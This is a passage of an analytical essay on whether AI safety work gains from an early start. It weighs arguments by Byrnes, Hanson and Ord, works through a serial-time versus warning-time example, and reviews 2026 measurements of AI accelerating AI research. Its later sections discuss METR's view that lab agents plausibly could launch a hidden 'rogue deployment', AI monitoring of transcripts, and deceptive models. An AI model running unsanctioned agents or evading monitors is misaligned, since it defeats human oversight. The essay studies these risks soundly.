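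He thinks anyone who seriously means to wait should have a schedule for what to begin and when. Sana Zakaria made much the same complaint about people who think it is too early to act on mirror life.

Anthropic set an early warning threshold for how much AI was speeding up its own research. In August 2026 the company told the public that the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it allowed that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought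 those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. So even a threshold chosen in advance led to disagreement once the measurements came close to it.

Specialists also have trouble judging how fast AI is progressing. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours on METR's measure by the end of the year. By early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original guess, but the tasks had changed by then, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the METR team studying Anthropic had not expected to find a substantial speed-up.

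Yudkowsky's argument is weaker as a prediction that people would fail to act without an agreed alarm. Hundreds of people went into alignment research without one, and the leaders of the main companies called for slower development while experts were still disputing the evidence. The lack of an alarm probably delays treaties far more than it delays research, because a researcher or donor can act on a private judgement, while a government that wants a treaty needs other governments to agree.

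### Byrnes's objections

In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a point-by-point reply, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2019) accepted that there would be much more to do once people were building the dangerous systems, but denied that there was little to do in 2019. He argued that researchers could already ask how to make a system safe if it came out of the learning methods then in use, or how to define a limit on an AI's effect on the world precisely enough to design for it. He didn't expect further progress in AI to make such questions much easier.

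He also thought that people were already missing chances to make important choices. Today's research determines what kind of AI people will build later, and some kinds will be harder to control than others. If researchers can show that a line of work is dangerous decades before it succeeds, the world has a fair chance of agreeing to drop it, but almost no chance once somebody has posted working code online.

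A current example supports Byrnes and Hanson about equally. Today's leading models write out much of their reasoning in readable words, which lets a monitor look for bad intentions. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord called this an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety. He thought that research which gave it up for better performance could be among the most harmful ever done. Early researchers could not have planned around an advantage they did not expect, as Hanson would have predicted. But companies are deciding now whether to keep it, and they may not be able to reverse that decision.

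Hanson had also pointed to citation statistics as evidence that progress comes in small steps. Byrnes replied that these statistics are compatible with sudden advances. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Poincaré conjecture for about a century when Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on earlier work, but until then nobody knew how close that work had come to a proof.

Byrnes's strongest objection applies even if AI progresses gradually, as Hanson expects. Byrnes imagines that it takes N years to build very powerful AI and N + 5 years to learn how to make it safe. Accidents then get worse each year, and everyone can see them, but developers don't yet know how to fix the underlying faults. Each proposed remedy fails or makes the system less useful, so developers carry on with the more capable designs. The incidents of 2026 resemble the start of this scenario, although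 the companies that slowed some of their training reacted better than Byrnes imagined.

He was less worried than Hanson about crying wolf, because most of the AI safety writing he saw was careful not to promise a date. That may have been true in 2019, but Ord, who favours preparing early, now shares some of Hanson's concern. He expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes quietly, because the press treated a well-known scenario set in that year as a firm prediction.

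### Ord's factors

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord asks which kinds of work gain from an early start. That question is more useful than a general verdict for or against waiting.

Ord's reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness, is that work on distant risks is more likely to be misdirected than work on near ones. A researcher might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then find that another risk mattered more, that policy was the better approach, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

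He set four considerations against this:

- Course setting means working out whether an effort is going in the right direction. A correction made early improves all the years that follow.
- Self-improvement here means people and organisations getting better at their work, for instance by taking a degree. The sooner they do it, the longer they can use the new skill.
- Growth means using labour to obtain more labour. Ord thought that an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
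- Serial depth is the extent to which work consists of steps that must follow one another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

Ord was least sure about serial depth. He thought it gave some reason to begin research early, but he could not tell how early, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

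Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Work on growth or on finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much. Together these guesses imply a difference of about a factor of a hundred between the two kinds of work, but he did not derive them from any data.

The record since then is more mixed. MIRI's mathematics of idealised agents fits Ord's description of nearsighted research fairly well. The 2017 method for learning from human preferences was also specific research, but it proved useful within five years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was specific too, yet it also brought people into the field. Ord had allowed for this when he wrote that some early research might be worthwhile for the credibility and recruits it attracted.

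Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, or around 2039 to 2049. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers. His median date is now 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. Such AI would be more capable than the AI in the survey, but by his current estimate the old assumption was only slightly too long.

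Others think it was far too long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, sometime in 2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. If they are right, much of the specialist research that Ord advised leaving for later decades ought to be nearly finished.

### Warning time and serial time: an illustration

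Warning time runs from the first widely accepted sign that a technology is coming until its risks arrive. Serial time is how long the safety work takes even with plenty of people, because each step has to wait for the one before it. Waiting for a visible project is safe only if the warning time is longer than the serial time. Mosca's rule makes a similar comparison for encryption.

As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers need three years to find a way of aligning a powerful system and two years to test it. Independent experts then need three more years to check the results and persuade companies and regulators to adopt the method. These steps must happen in order, so the serial time is eight years, and hiring more people won't shorten it. A group that waits for the sign will finish four years early if it gets twelve years of warning, but two years late if it gets six.

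The table gives the number of years before the sign that work would have to begin.

| Serial time | 3 years of warning | 6 years of warning | 12 years of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 years | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 years | 12 | 9 | 3 |

Nobody knows the warning time in advance. If 3, 6 and 12 years are equally likely, a group that waits for the sign has a one-in-three chance of finishing the eight-year job in time. A group that starts five years before the sign would finish in time in all three cases, but it may solve the wrong problem.

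If early work has an even chance of being irrelevant, the early group succeeds half the time and does better than the group that waits. If the chance is nine in ten, roughly Ord's guess about specific research, the early group succeeds only one time in ten, and waiting is the better option for anyone who has to choose between the two.

If a funder can afford both early and late work, the early work adds something whenever the late work would miss the deadline. Doing both raises the success rate from 33 to 67 percent if the early work has an even chance of being irrelevant, and from 33 to 40 percent if that chance is nine in ten. Even the smaller gain of seven percentage points may be well worth funding if the early work is cheap and the stakes are very high. It is worth less if the early work uses up people or public patience that the later work will need.

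The example treats relevance and warning time as unrelated, which probably undervalues early work. Ord observes that if transformative AI comes in 2028, the world and its main technologies will look much as they do now, whereas by 2035 the core methods of AI may have changed. Research on existing systems is therefore more likely to be relevant if the warning is short because AI arrives soon. If AI takes decades, that research is more likely to be wasted, but there will also be more time to start again.

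### What still has a long lead time in late 2026

AI already has visible development projects, run by some of the best-known companies in the world, so nobody needs to wait for one to appear. People still have to decide which safety work could take longer than the time left, and estimates of that time range from about a year to several decades.

The speed-up at Anthropic has made the shorter estimates more common. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an eleven-week investigation in which METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. These estimates are uncertain, however. Different analyses of the tests give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.

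Ord still thinks that people who work on AI risk are probably neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a field, completing a doctorate or doing foundational research. His example is a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He sees one chance in five that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. Under the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, it loses most of that value. Ord proposes that people specialise, with some preparing for an early arrival and others for a late one. That seems sensible as long as neither group assumes that the other has the date wrong.

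Agreements between countries may have the longest lead times. Ord told Wiblin that the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they were getting rid of bombers by sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. He thinks people come up with such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time, and complains that many who call a deal on AI impossible to verify have thought about it for less than a day. He also expects increasingly capable systems to make the danger easier for politicians to see. If so, governments may be able to negotiate later, but somebody has to work out methods of verification before they start.

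Governments and companies can also lengthen the warning time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already accelerating AI development at the company. The report, as quoted by The Decoder, argues for having the option to slow or pause development so that alignment research can keep up. In the eight-year example with six years of warning, a delay of a little over two years would provide enough time for the work, which no amount of hiring could do. A pause also has risks, since developers could stockpile computer chips during it and race when it ended. It also needs preparation, because it is unlikely to last if nobody can verify it.

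### Whether cheap AI research labour favours waiting

A newer argument for waiting is that AI will soon do alignment research itself. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, but at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of it. Claude made the ratings, so the figures depend partly on its judgement of its own contribution.

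This is Hanson's investment argument with a much higher rate of return. If a thousand hours of research will soon cost what one hour costs today, a donor might do better to save the money and pay for the research later.

Using AI for alignment research saves effort only if people can trust the results. Programs can be tested, so a company can have AI write a thousand versions and keep the best. Alignment research often has no such test, and a mistaken argument that a system is safe can look just like a sound one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the same divide in METR's November tests. Models did very well where a computer could check the answer. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, which is typical work for alignment researchers, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also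 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The models doing the research are also the ones whose goals are in doubt. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents working inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Companies already rely on automated checks for much of their agents' activity. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further look, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Ord adds that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to a model misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it. A field that delegated most of its work could end up with fewer people able to judge the results.

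Cheap AI labour speeds up AI development as well as safety work, and probably speeds up development more, because progress there is easier to measure. In the invented example, suppose AI does the five years of research and testing ten times as fast, while independent checking and adoption still take three years. The total time falls from eight years to three and a half. If the same AI also cuts the warning time from six years to three, the safety work still finishes half a year late. But if people had prepared better ways of checking in advance, and this saved a year, the work would finish half a year early.

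The prospect of AI systems doing alignment research is a good reason to postpone work that they will do well and people can easily verify. It is also a reason to hurry with methods for checking their research and detecting deceptive models, since those methods are needed before anyone relies on the results.

The weakness in judgement may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. But choosing a next step is narrower than knowing whether a powerful system is safe, and experienced researchers could still assess Claude's choices. If models come to judge such questions better than any person, researchers will need another way to tell whether to believe them.
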